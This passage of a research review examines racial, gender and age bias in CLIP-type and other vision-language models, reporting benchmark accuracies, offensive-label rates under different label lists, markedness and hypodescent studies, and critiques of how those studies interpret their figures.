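| Test set and race label | Men, blurred | Women, blurred | Men, mixed | Women, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace: Black | 79.3% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| FairFace: White | 91.3% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| FairFace: Indian | 90.8% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| FairFace: Latino | 90.4% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| FairFace: Middle Eastern | 95.7% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
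| FairFace: Southeast Asian | 83.0% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 97.1% |
| FairFace: East Asian | 80.7% | 98.2% | 90.6% | 97.0% |
| UTKFace: Black | 95.4% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| UTKFace: White | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| UTKFace: Indian | 91.7% | 97.4% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| UTKFace: Asian | 73.1% | 98.3% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| UTKFace: Other | 84.2% | 97.4% | 90.4% | 95.6% |

The largest gap in gender accuracy is 25.6 points, between Asian men (73.1%) and White women (98.7%) on UTKFace. On FairFace the largest is 18.9 points, between Black men (79.3%) and East Asian women (98.2%). Both gaps come from the blurred model. Unlike the commercial programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, it erred mainly on men, and it labelled about one in five Black men in FairFace as women.

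High accuracy for women and low accuracy for men of the same race suggest that the boundary between the captions is badly placed for that group. The mixed model's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy was 9.9 points higher for Black men but 6.2 points lower for Black women, so its average for Black faces was only about two points higher. The trade-off was better for East Asian faces, with accuracy 9.9 points higher for men and 1.2 points lower for women.

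The same model scored 79.3% on Black men in FairFace and 95.4% on Black men in UTKFace. A result for Black men on one set of photographs is therefore a weak predictor of the result on another.

### People who described themselves

FairFace's labels record what crowd workers perceived, whereas the people pictured in Sony AI's FHIBE dataset reported their own pronouns and ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the dataset and a test of CLIP on it. The first release has 10,318 images, all from paid participants who gave consent. Because the photographs did not come from the web, they are unlikely to be in CLIP's training data.

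The researchers gave CLIP sixteen gender-related captions, some of which left the gender unspecified. CLIP chose an unspecified caption with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he/him" and 0.38 for people who use "she/her". These numbers aren't comparable to the 95% or 97% on FairFace, where every label was either male or female.

CLIP labeled gender most accurately for people whose hair fitted the stereotype for their pronouns, such as men with short hair or none, and often misgendered people whose hair did not, such as men with long hair. An average over mostly conventional-looking people would hide this weakness. The CLIP results by ancestry concern descriptions of the surroundings, such as whether a scene looks rural, not labels for a person's race or ancestry.

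The team also tested BLIP-2, a model that gives text answers to questions about an image. Its error rate on pronouns was five times as high for people who use "she/her" as for people who use "he/him".

### Models that answer in text

Many newer systems, like BLIP-2, pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes an answer. Their accuracy depends on the image encoder, the language model and the wording of the question, so their scores are not directly comparable with CLIP's.

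Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested nine such models on FairFace in 2026. Three were autoregressive, meaning they write an answer piece by piece from left to right. The other six were diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. The researchers drew 142 validation images for each of the fourteen combinations of race and gender. They asked the models to give gender in one word, "male" or "female", and to choose race from FairFace's seven categories, listed as options A to G.

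The table gives the results for five of the models with the looser crop, which includes some background. InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are autoregressive, and the others are diffusion models.

| Accuracy | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Dream-VL | LaViDa-LLaDA | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, all faces | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Race, all faces | 69% | 68% | 68% | 51% | 24% |
| Black | 90% | 87% | 92% | 73% | 52% |
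| East Asian | 92% | 87% | 94% | 81% | 32% |
| White | 80% | 84% | 79% | 78% | 35% |
| Indian | 70% | 76% | 76% | 73% | 24% |
| Middle Eastern | 58% | 54% | 48% | 20% | 21% |
| Latino | 54% | 39% | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 42% | 51% | 36% | 23% | 0% |

Each race has 284 images, so most of these scores have a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points. The differences between races are much larger than that. The best three models identified about nine in ten Black and East Asian faces but only about a third to a half of Southeast Asian ones. Three of the six diffusion models, including one that is not in the table, did worse on Latino faces than the 14% expected from guessing among seven options.

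InternVL2.5's 69% is slightly higher than the 64.2% that AlDahoul and colleagues found for zero-shot CLIP, and slightly lower than the 72% for FairFace's own 2019 model. The CLIP and FairFace figures come from the full validation set, which has a larger share of White faces. Reweighting InternVL2.5's results to match would raise its score to about 70%. The open models in this test are small, with about seven or eight billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems of late 2026 might do better.

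A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each true label received each answer. It shows which races a model confuses, which overall accuracy does not. Atabuzzaman and Thomas published part of one, giving the two most common answers for each race from four of the models, using the tight crop.

| FairFace label | LLaVA-1.5 | LaViDa-Dream | LaViDa-LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | East Asian 73%, Middle Eastern 14% | East Asian 84%, Middle Eastern 6% | East Asian 42%, Indian 32% |
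| Latino | White 37%, Latino 24% | East Asian 63%, Black 19% | Indian 37%, White 24% |
| Middle Eastern | White 45%, Middle Eastern 22% | East Asian 44%, White 26% | White 35%, Indian 25% |
| White | White 80%, East Asian 13% | White 56%, East Asian 34% | White 64%, East Asian 18% |

Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the crowd workers also had to judge by appearance. But doubtful labels would affect all the models similarly, and the models' errors differ. LaViDa-Dream called 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often called them Indian. The two models share an image encoder and a training procedure but use different language models, so the language model seems to influence which race the system names.

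A better image encoder might not solve the problem, because the features from existing encoders already contain much of the relevant information. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the image features of many models, using a different set of photographs, labelled with four ethnic categories. The best result was 95.8%, with features from a small version of DeepSeek-VL2, a model that answers in text. CLIP's features were competitive. This part of the study was not zero-shot, despite the title, and four categories are easier to separate than seven. The result is best compared with those of the linear probes, which also beat typed labels in OpenAI's race test.

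### Have the gaps between groups narrowed?

The commercial programs of 2017 had gaps of 21 to 34 points in gender accuracy between their best and worst groups. The CLIP-type models had smaller gaps on FairFace, but *DataComp*'s blurred model had a gap of 25.6 points on UTKFace, which is within the 2017 range. Newer models did not always have smaller gaps. On FairFace, the gap across the fourteen groups was 3.0 points for zero-shot CLIP in 2021. In 2023 it was 18.9 points for *DataComp*'s blurred model and 8.2 points for the mixed one, although both were better than the 2021 model at recognising objects in general.

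For models that answer in text, the evidence covers differences between men and women but not among the fourteen groups. With the looser crop, the difference in accuracy between men and women was under 6 points for all nine models in the 2026 test, and 0.2 points for Dream-VL. With the tight crop, it was much larger for several diffusion models, and its direction varied: MMaDA was 23 points less accurate for women than for men, while LaViDa-Dream was 13 points more accurate for women. MMaDA's accuracy for women rose from 69% with the tight crop to 94% with the looser one, which shows more than the face, so its similar accuracy for men and women with the looser crop depends on hair, clothing or background being visible.

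Atabuzzaman and Thomas report accuracy by gender and by race separately. A model with equal scores for men and women could still do badly on Southeast Asian men, for example, if it did well on other men. Their sample of 142 faces per group would allow a rough check, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a group with 97% accuracy.

The group with the most errors can also differ between models. The FHIBE team compared two face detectors, which are programs that only locate faces. Both did worst on a group of people who use "he/him", but for one detector the group was lighter-skinned people of African ancestry, and for the other it was people of European ancestry with a somewhat darker skin type.

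## What happens when the list of labels changes?

In the earlier tests, almost every face had a suitable label on the list. OpenAI also tested CLIP with labels that no face should receive. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which researchers gave the ViT-L/14 model 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four named animals ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). A face does not show whether someone is a thief, so the researchers counted every crime-related or animal label as an error.

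### Crime-related and animal labels in 2021

| FairFace label | Crime-related label | Animal label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces an animal label almost twice as often as faces from any other group. If the sample had the same make-up as FairFace's validation set, CLIP gave about 200 Black people such a label. The confidence interval for the rate among Black faces is 12.6% to 16.4%, so chance does not explain the gap.

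The crime-related labels followed a different order. White and Indian faces received the most, and Black faces were in the middle. CLIP also gave these labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. (The race figures imply an overall rate of about 15% and the gender figures about 13%, a small mismatch that OpenAI does not explain.)

The gap between men and women also appears in a test where CLIP doesn't choose from a list of labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) measured how close 59 crime words are to pictures of men and of women in CLIP's embedding space. Every word except "felony" was closer to the pictures of men. Almost all of the words also appeared more often in captions of men than of women, but the size of the bias in the captions only weakly predicted its size in CLIP.

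### Adding the label "child"

People under 20 had the highest error rates. About 18% of them received a crime-related label and 14% an animal label. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran the test again with one extra label, "child". The table shows the share of each age group that received either kind of offensive label.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
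| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The softmax rule explains why one word could do this. For any two labels $a$ and $b$ on the list, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{100\,(c_a - c_b)}$$

and no other label appears in the formula. A new label therefore shrinks all the old shares by the same factor and leaves their order as it was. It can win a face for itself, but it cannot move a face from one old label to another.

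Suppose a photograph of a seven-year-old boy has these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Cosine similarity | Share without "child" | Share with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious person | 0.220 | 51% | 5% |
| White man | 0.215 | 31% | 3% |
| Animal | 0.210 | 19% | 2% |
| Child | 0.250 | – | 91% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) None of the original labels describes the boy well, since the ones that name a race and gender presumably said "man" or "woman". "Suspicious person" scores barely higher than another poor match, but once "child" is added, it scores much higher than any other label.

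OpenAI's results fit this account. The error rate fell in every age group, as it must if a new label can only take faces away from the others. It fell by far the most for young children, by half for teenagers, and by about one percentage point or less for adults, whom "child" does not describe. But CLIP had not changed, so a user who forgot to include "child" would get the old error rates.

Extra labels can also make CLIP less accurate. OpenAI asked CLIP to choose among at least six captions for stills from surveillance cameras, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When OpenAI added a caption that was nearly right, such as one that described a white car as red, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption for 40.7% of the images. Similarly, CLIP named celebrities correctly 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 names and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000.

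Even when CLIP's top label is good, stereotypes can appear further down the list. Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on portraits of members of Congress and recorded every label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

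### A list with no race labels

Birhane and colleagues kept OpenAI's seven offensive labels but replaced the fourteen race-and-gender labels with a single label, "human being". They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background. The people in the portraits had agreed to take part for pay and chose their own race and gender from a short list.

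The researchers tested fourteen CLIP-type models, which were saved versions of five designs. Some were trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-text pairs, and others on LAION-2B, which has about two billion. Three designs, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, had versions trained on each collection. ViT-L/14 is almost three times as large as either of the other two. The table shows how often each model's top label was "criminal", with the LAION-400M result before the arrow.

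| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
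| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

The paper's abstract reports that the probability of "criminal" rose "by 65% and 69%" for Black and Latino men with the larger model. These figures are percentage points. For Black men, the probability rose from 12% to 77%, which is more than six times as high. A 65 percent increase would have raised it only to about 20%.

More data had the opposite effect on the two smaller designs. "Criminal" became less common for every group except White women with ViT-B/16, and "human being" became more common for all eight groups. Animal labels were close to zero throughout. (One sentence in the paper states that the models chose animal labels for people, but its own figures contradict this.)

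The rise for ViT-L/14 also looks different if we pool the crime-related labels, as OpenAI did. Among Black men, "suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, so training on the larger dataset mostly replaced one crime-related label with another. The share of Black men with any crime-related label fell by about one point, while the share of White men rose by two. The increases were much larger among women, at 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. The change in labels still matters, because "criminal" is arguably worse than "suspicious person". But the figures for Black and Latino men do not show that the model moved many of them from "human being" to a crime-related label.

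These results also don't establish a general law about large datasets. The ViT-L/14 comparison includes only one model trained on two billion pairs. Birhane and colleagues point out that the makers of that dataset also set a looser similarity threshold for the pairs they kept, so size wasn't the only difference.

A much broader comparison found that more data usually helped, though on other tasks. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on photographs in which a misleading cue could cause errors. One task was to recognise blond hair, which is easier to get right for women because blond men are rare in the pictures. Another was to identify types of car against misleading backgrounds. Each model was scored by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Models with more training data tended to score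 higher, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). For cars, model size had almost no correlation with the score (0.05). Among models trained on collections of roughly two billion pairs, those trained on a curated collection averaged 78.7% on the worst car group, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered one. None of these tasks involved crime labels, so the findings don't contradict the results for ViT-L/14, but they are a reason not to blame size alone.

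### Why do the two lists single out different groups?

When the list included race labels, White faces received the most crime-related labels. Without race labels, Black men were labeled "criminal" at the highest rate among men in all six combinations of the three designs and two datasets, and Latino men had the second-highest rate in five. Black women had the highest rate among women in all six.

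Whether CLIP chooses a crime-related label depends on the other labels available as well as on how strongly it associates the face with crime. For a Black woman in OpenAI's test, the alternatives included a label that named both her race and her gender, while in the test by Birhane and colleagues the main alternative was "human being".

One possible reason for the high White figure is that CLIP matches White faces only weakly to labels such as "white man", so "criminal" or "suspicious person" needs less similarity to score higher. In OpenAI's race test, zero-shot CLIP put only 58.3% of White faces in the White category, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white. If this explanation is right, East Asian faces would rarely receive another label because their own fits them so well.

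This is an inference, and OpenAI did not report the similarity scores needed to test it. It also leaves some of the pattern unexplained. A White face could avoid a crime-related label by matching any of the fourteen race-and-gender labels more closely, even "Latino man". And Indian faces had nearly the same rate as White faces, although there is no similar evidence that "Indian" is a weak label.

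The two tests also differed in other ways. FairFace consists of varied snapshots, including many of children, while the Chicago portraits are uniform. The models had different training data, and the headline figures from Birhane and colleagues cover only the label "criminal".

An earlier version of their audit allows a more direct comparison because it included OpenAI's own ViT-L/14. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that this model labeled only 13.4% of the Chicago portraits "human being" and gave the remaining 87% an offensive label. In OpenAI's test with 21 labels, the offensive share was about 20%. The two tests used different photographs, but the audit's shorter list of labels is the more likely cause of most of the gap, since the Chicago portraits are the easier set.

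### The same labels with other training data

*DataComp* repeated OpenAI's test on its "blurred" and "mixed" models, which differ only in their training data. It split the test in two, combining the fourteen race-and-gender labels with the crime-related labels in one part and with the animal labels in the other.

Animal labels almost disappeared. No racial group exceeded 0.2% for either model. The split cannot be the reason, because removing the crime-related labels from the list leaves the animal labels with fewer competitors, which can only help them. Crime-related labels remained common:

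| Crime-related labels on FairFace | OpenAI, 2021 | Blurred | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Black | 16.4% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

The blurred model gave the most crime-related labels to White faces, as OpenAI's model had, and the fewest to Black faces. The mixed model gave the fewest to White faces and the most to Southeast Asian faces. On UTKFace, too, White faces had the highest rate with the blurred model (16.1%) and the lowest with the mixed model (10.8%). Both models used the same labels, so the difference comes from the training data. Putting race labels on the list therefore does not always produce a high rate for White faces.

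The language of the labels may matter as well. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, translated crime and animal captions into ten languages and ran them through three multilingual versions of CLIP. For the same faces, their measure of one model's racial disparity on crime captions was 0.13 in Spanish and 17.27 in Finnish. These figures call for caution because the researchers had a language model translate the captions and checked only a few of the translations, and some of the crime figures in their text do not match their tables.

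### Does the forced choice create the errors?

One objection to all these tests is that CLIP has to choose a label from the list. If a researcher offers seven insults and one neutral label, random choice would produce an insult 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's model chose an insult for 87% of the Chicago portraits. "Human being" is also a strange caption for a portrait, because people who post pictures are more likely to write "man", "woman" or a name. "Suspicious person" at least contains an ordinary word for what the picture shows. On this view, the tests show that the list was badly designed, and the "child" result shows how easily a better list removes the errors.

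Birhane and colleagues concede that a different choice of labels, neutral term, caption template or model could "trivially" flip their results. But they reply that they did nothing unusual to get them. They took the offensive labels from OpenAI's paper, used the standard template, copied the procedure from the official example code and chose photographs that should have been easy to classify. Even so, they found the harmful results hard to avoid.

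This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that they picked the labels for effect. It also describes a real risk, because CLIP users write their own lists and may leave out labels that some faces need. But the absolute rates still depend on the list. Because the 77% for Black men was measured with seven other labels available, it is not an estimate of how often the model would call a Black man a criminal in ordinary use.

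Forcing the model to choose from a list explains why people receive bad labels, but not why some groups receive them more often. Everyone in the Chicago portraits wore the same T-shirt, and the model chose from the same eight labels for each of them. Yet the large model trained on two billion pairs labeled 77% of Black men and 29% of Asian men as criminals. In preliminary checks, Birhane and colleagues found that the crime labels correlated strongly with facial measurements such as the ratio of width to height and the prominence of the cheekbones.

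*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* offers a standard for such cases. If people from different backgrounds would not agree on who deserves a label, accuracy has little meaning, and the model should give the label to every group at the same rate. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for receiving the label and $Z$ for the group,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z_1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z_2)$$

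for any two groups $z_1$ and $z_2$. All the models discussed here fail this standard on crime-related labels. However, the size of the failure, and even which group does worst, can change with the list and the training data. A single list is therefore weak evidence about which group a model associates with crime. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) makes a related criticism of earlier work, which relied on a short list of crime-related captions.

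### A model that can decline

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara et al., 2026) tested what happens when a model has the option of not answering. The experiment used SteerViT, which takes a photograph and a phrase such as "the red car" and highlights the matching part of the picture. SteerViT is not a version of CLIP, but it has the same restriction. It applies a softmax across the image patches, so the highlighting always adds up to 100%, even if nothing in the picture matches the phrase.

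The researchers arranged four computer-generated people in a grid. The people differed only in apparent race, and each appeared in every position. With crime words, SteerViT picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often than with occupation names (95% interval: 1.1 to 17.2). With "the monkey", it picked the Black person 12.8 points more often than with "the dog". In real photographs of groups, the gap between crime words and occupation names was smaller but more precisely estimated, at 2.6 points (1.9 to 3.3).

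Azizi and colleagues ran the crime test on four other models that locate things from a description, including CLIPSeg, which builds on CLIP. Their differences ranged from −1.0 to +0.6 points, practically no effect. So models that match text to images do not inevitably associate crime words with Black people. In SteerViT, the association arose mainly in the last two of the six layers that feed the phrase into the image network. When only those two layers received the crime word and the others received "the person", 93% of the effect remained.

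The team then added an output that lets the model decline, and retrained the part of SteerViT that handles the phrase. The model had to point when asked for something visible, such as "the police officer", and decline when asked for something absent, such as "the pizza", or for "the criminal". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds of request, the original model's highlighting scored 0.52 and the new version scored 0.997. The retraining also penalised the model for treating otherwise identical people differently, and it cut the crime effect from 9.2 points to 1.4.

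A simpler remedy would be to reject any answer with low confidence. The researchers found that this works fairly well when the phrase is "pizza" and the picture has no pizza in it. It works poorly for "the criminal", because the model can confidently match that phrase to a person in the picture. A minimum similarity score for CLIP might fail for the same reason, though they did not test that. Their own solution, a new model, rejected 99.8% of the sensitive words it was trained on at the usual cut-off, but only 62% of the sensitive words it was not trained on.

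## What do the model's errors show about the categories it has learned?

Zero-shot CLIP labeled only 58.3% of FairFace's White faces as White, although its image embeddings separate these faces fairly well. Why does the typed label "white" work so badly?

Researchers proposed two explanations in 2022. Captions may seldom mention that someone is white, so that a White face matches "a person" about as well as "a white person". Or CLIP may have learned an old American rule that classifies people of mixed ancestry by the minority side of their family. The explanations overlap, but the first concerns when captions mention race, and the second concerns how people are assigned to a race.

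### "A person" or "a white person"?

*Markedness*, in the sense used here, is the tendency to name a trait in some groups and leave it unsaid in the group that counts as the default. Linguists call the named groups *marked* and the default group *unmarked*. For example, English has "lioness" for the female but just "lion" for the male. Similarly, "female pilot" is a more familiar phrase than "male pilot".

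*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP had learned this habit. It compared each of the 86,744 faces in FairFace's training set with eight captions. Seven named a race, as in "a photo of a Black person", and the eighth was just "a photo of a person". A face counted as unmarked if it matched the plain caption better than any of the other seven, regardless of whether CLIP would have named the right race.

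| FairFace label | Plain caption matched best |
|---|---|
| White | 47.9% |
| Middle Eastern | about 17% |
| Latino, Black | 5.0% or less |
| East Asian, Indian, Southeast Asian | less than 1.5% |

Each group has thousands of faces, so sampling error is at most about one percentage point. Although "a photo of a white person" was on the list, the plain caption was a better match for almost half of the White faces. OpenAI's race test apparently had no plain caption, so CLIP could have put many of these faces in another category because they matched "white" only weakly. This link between the two results is plausible but tentative, because Wolfe and Caliskan used ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP than OpenAI's default.

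The researchers then replaced the race captions with two for gender. CLIP usually chose one of these, but it chose the plain caption for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. The gap was widest among children and teenagers. CLIP chose the plain caption for 59.0% of boys and 38.1% of girls aged three to nine, compared with only 8.5% of women in their thirties.

Given a plain caption and nine age captions, CLIP chose the plain one for 57.9% of people in their thirties, 6.7% of people over 70 and under 1% of children under ten. It also shifted to age captions at a younger age for women than for men. Among people aged 50 to 59, it chose the plain caption for 47.4% of men but only 25.3% of women.

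For combinations of race and gender, Wolfe and Caliskan compared White men with Black women, following the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe the overlapping discrimination that Black women face. CLIP ranked the plain caption above the race captions for at least 40% of White men in every age range, but for less than 15% of Black women in any. At ages 50 to 59, it ranked the plain caption above the age captions for 60.8% of White men and 20.2% of Black women. The pattern reversed for gender after age 50, when CLIP ranked the plain caption above the gender captions more often for Black women than for White men.

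The researchers' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that race, gender and age magnify each other's effects. If being White and being male each favoured the plain caption separately, the gap between White men and Black women would be wider than the gap between men and women in general, even if race and gender didn't magnify each other's effects. Figures for White women and Black men would show whether they do.

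### How alike are the faces in a group?

Wolfe and Caliskan also used a measure that needs no captions. The *self-similarity* of a group is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every two images in it. For a group $G$ of $n$ images,

$$s(G) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(I_i, I_j)$$

where $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$. If a trait that everyone in the group shares counts for a lot in the embeddings, they should cluster together and $s$ should be high.

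White faces had the lowest self-similarity of the seven races, at 0.573. Black faces scored 0.604, and Indian faces scored highest, at 0.626. Men scored 0.566 and women 0.592. Among 126 groups defined by race, gender and age, the ten least self-similar were all male, and six of them were White. The ten most self-similar were all groups of children under ten or people over 70, and six were female. Among people over 70, White men scored 0.613 and Black women 0.712.

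These scores are harder to interpret than the caption results, because everything in a photograph affects its embedding. If one group's pictures come from fewer countries or more similar occasions, their embeddings will lie closer together whatever role race plays. Babies may score as more self-similar because they look alike. A group can also evidently be spread out in the embedding space and still match its race label closely. Black men in their twenties, thirties and fifties were among the ten least self-similar groups, alongside White men, yet CLIP attached a race label to at least 95% of Black faces in the caption test.

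### Does the White default appear elsewhere?

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the caption test on FairFace, UTKFace and a set of 18,000 computer-generated portraits they call CausalFace. They compared the plain caption with just one other, the caption for the person's own group. The table shows how often the plain caption scored higher.

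| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Asian | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Men | 2.9% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Women | 6.6% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

The race result holds on all three sets, although its size varies, but the gender result does not. Men went unmarked more often than women on UTKFace, but less often on CausalFace. On FairFace the rate was zero for both, where Wolfe and Caliskan had found 26.7% and 15.2%. The 2024 test left out people under 20, but that can't explain the zeros, since some adults of both genders went unmarked in the earlier test. The details of the captions probably matter. Both teams used ViT-B/32, so their results on race agree across different photographs, but only for that model.

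Hausladen and colleagues also found that, among the generated portraits, plain captions such as "a photo of a person" matched Asian women best and Black men worst. White is therefore the "default" here only in the sense that adding "white" to the caption for a white face often fails to improve the match, whereas adding "Black" or "Asian" for a Black or Asian face nearly always improves it.

The default extends to nationality. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, used the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers all signed up in the United States. They asked BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, "Is this person an American?" It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. When they asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian portraits.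 CLIP can't answer questions, but its embeddings showed a similar bias, with portraits of White people more strongly associated with words such as "we" and "our" than portraits of Asian people were.

Recent image generators also have a White default, though researchers measure it differently. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". The analysis classed the people in over 96% of the 3,200 pictures as White. Gemini's pictures skewed towards women and GPT Image's towards men. The 2024 test of CLIP also found a consistent default for race but not for gender.

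### Faces halfway between two groups

*Hypodescent* is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status parent group. Its extreme form, the "one-drop rule", helped expand slavery and enforce segregation in the United States. It also persists in how people perceive faces. In 2011 the psychologist Arnold Ho and three colleagues showed people faces that changed gradually from Black or Asian to White, and found that viewers tended to put the intermediate faces in the minority group.

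Wolfe and colleagues adapted this experiment for CLIP, again using ViT-B/32:

1. Take a portrait of someone who identifies as Asian, Black or Latino from the Chicago Face Database, and one of a White person of the same gender.
2. Find the lists of numbers from which an image generator can reproduce each portrait.
3. Move from the first list to the second in 20 equal steps and generate a face at each one. This gives 21 faces, counting both ends, and the minority portrait's share falls by five percentage points each time.
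4. Compare every face with two captions, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a white person", and record which fits better.

They made 1,000 such series for each pairing. The table shows how often CLIP chose the minority caption when the minority portrait made up 75%, 50% or 25% of the mixture.

| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
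| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

If the boundary were exactly halfway, the middle column would be close to 50%. For women it is far above that in all three pairings. Wolfe and colleagues count Black–White men as a fourth case of hypodescent and report no effect for Asian–White and Latino–White men. The fourth case is doubtful because the 53.8% for Black–White men is barely distinguishable from an even split. With 1,000 series, the margin of error is about 3 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same portraits appear in several series. The 45.2% for Latino–White men may be a slight lean toward White.

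CLIP's pattern also differs from the human one. Ho's team found stronger hypodescent for men than for women, and for Black ancestry than for Asian ancestry. CLIP showed it mainly for women, and most strongly for Asian women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Captions may describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to visible signs of race in women, or women of colour may have been rare in the training data.

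### A racial hierarchy or missing captions?

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embeddings contain the values of American racial hierarchy. Their similarity scores also fit a simpler explanation, that similarity to the White caption varies little from face to face. As a face changed from Black to White, its average similarity to the Black caption changed too, but its similarity to the White caption hardly moved. Across all the images in a series, the standard deviation of similarity was 0.007 to 0.010 for the White caption and 0.013 to 0.028 for the minority captions.

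A flat White score is enough to produce a lopsided boundary. Let $m$ be the minority portrait's share of the mixture, and suppose that similarity to the minority caption rises steadily with it, as $a + bm$, while similarity to the White caption stays at $w$. The two captions tie at

$$m^* = \frac{w-a}{b}$$

and the minority caption wins for every face with a larger share. The result looks like hypodescent whenever $m^*$ is below one half.

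Suppose the minority caption scores 0.24 on the White portrait and 0.30 on the minority one, while the White caption scores 0.26 on every face in the series (the numbers are invented). The captions tie one third of the way from the White portrait to the minority one, so the halfway face gets the minority label by 0.27 to 0.26. If the White caption scored 0.275 on every face instead, the halfway face would get the White label. The label would change only because one caption scored higher overall, with no change in how CLIP treats mixed faces.

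The White caption could be weak because the captions CLIP trained on seldom mention whiteness. CLIP would then have had few chances to learn what "white" adds to "person", and the White caption should behave almost like "a photo of a person", which it does. Across the images in each series, similarity to "a photo of a person" had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.82 with similarity to the White caption, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority captions.

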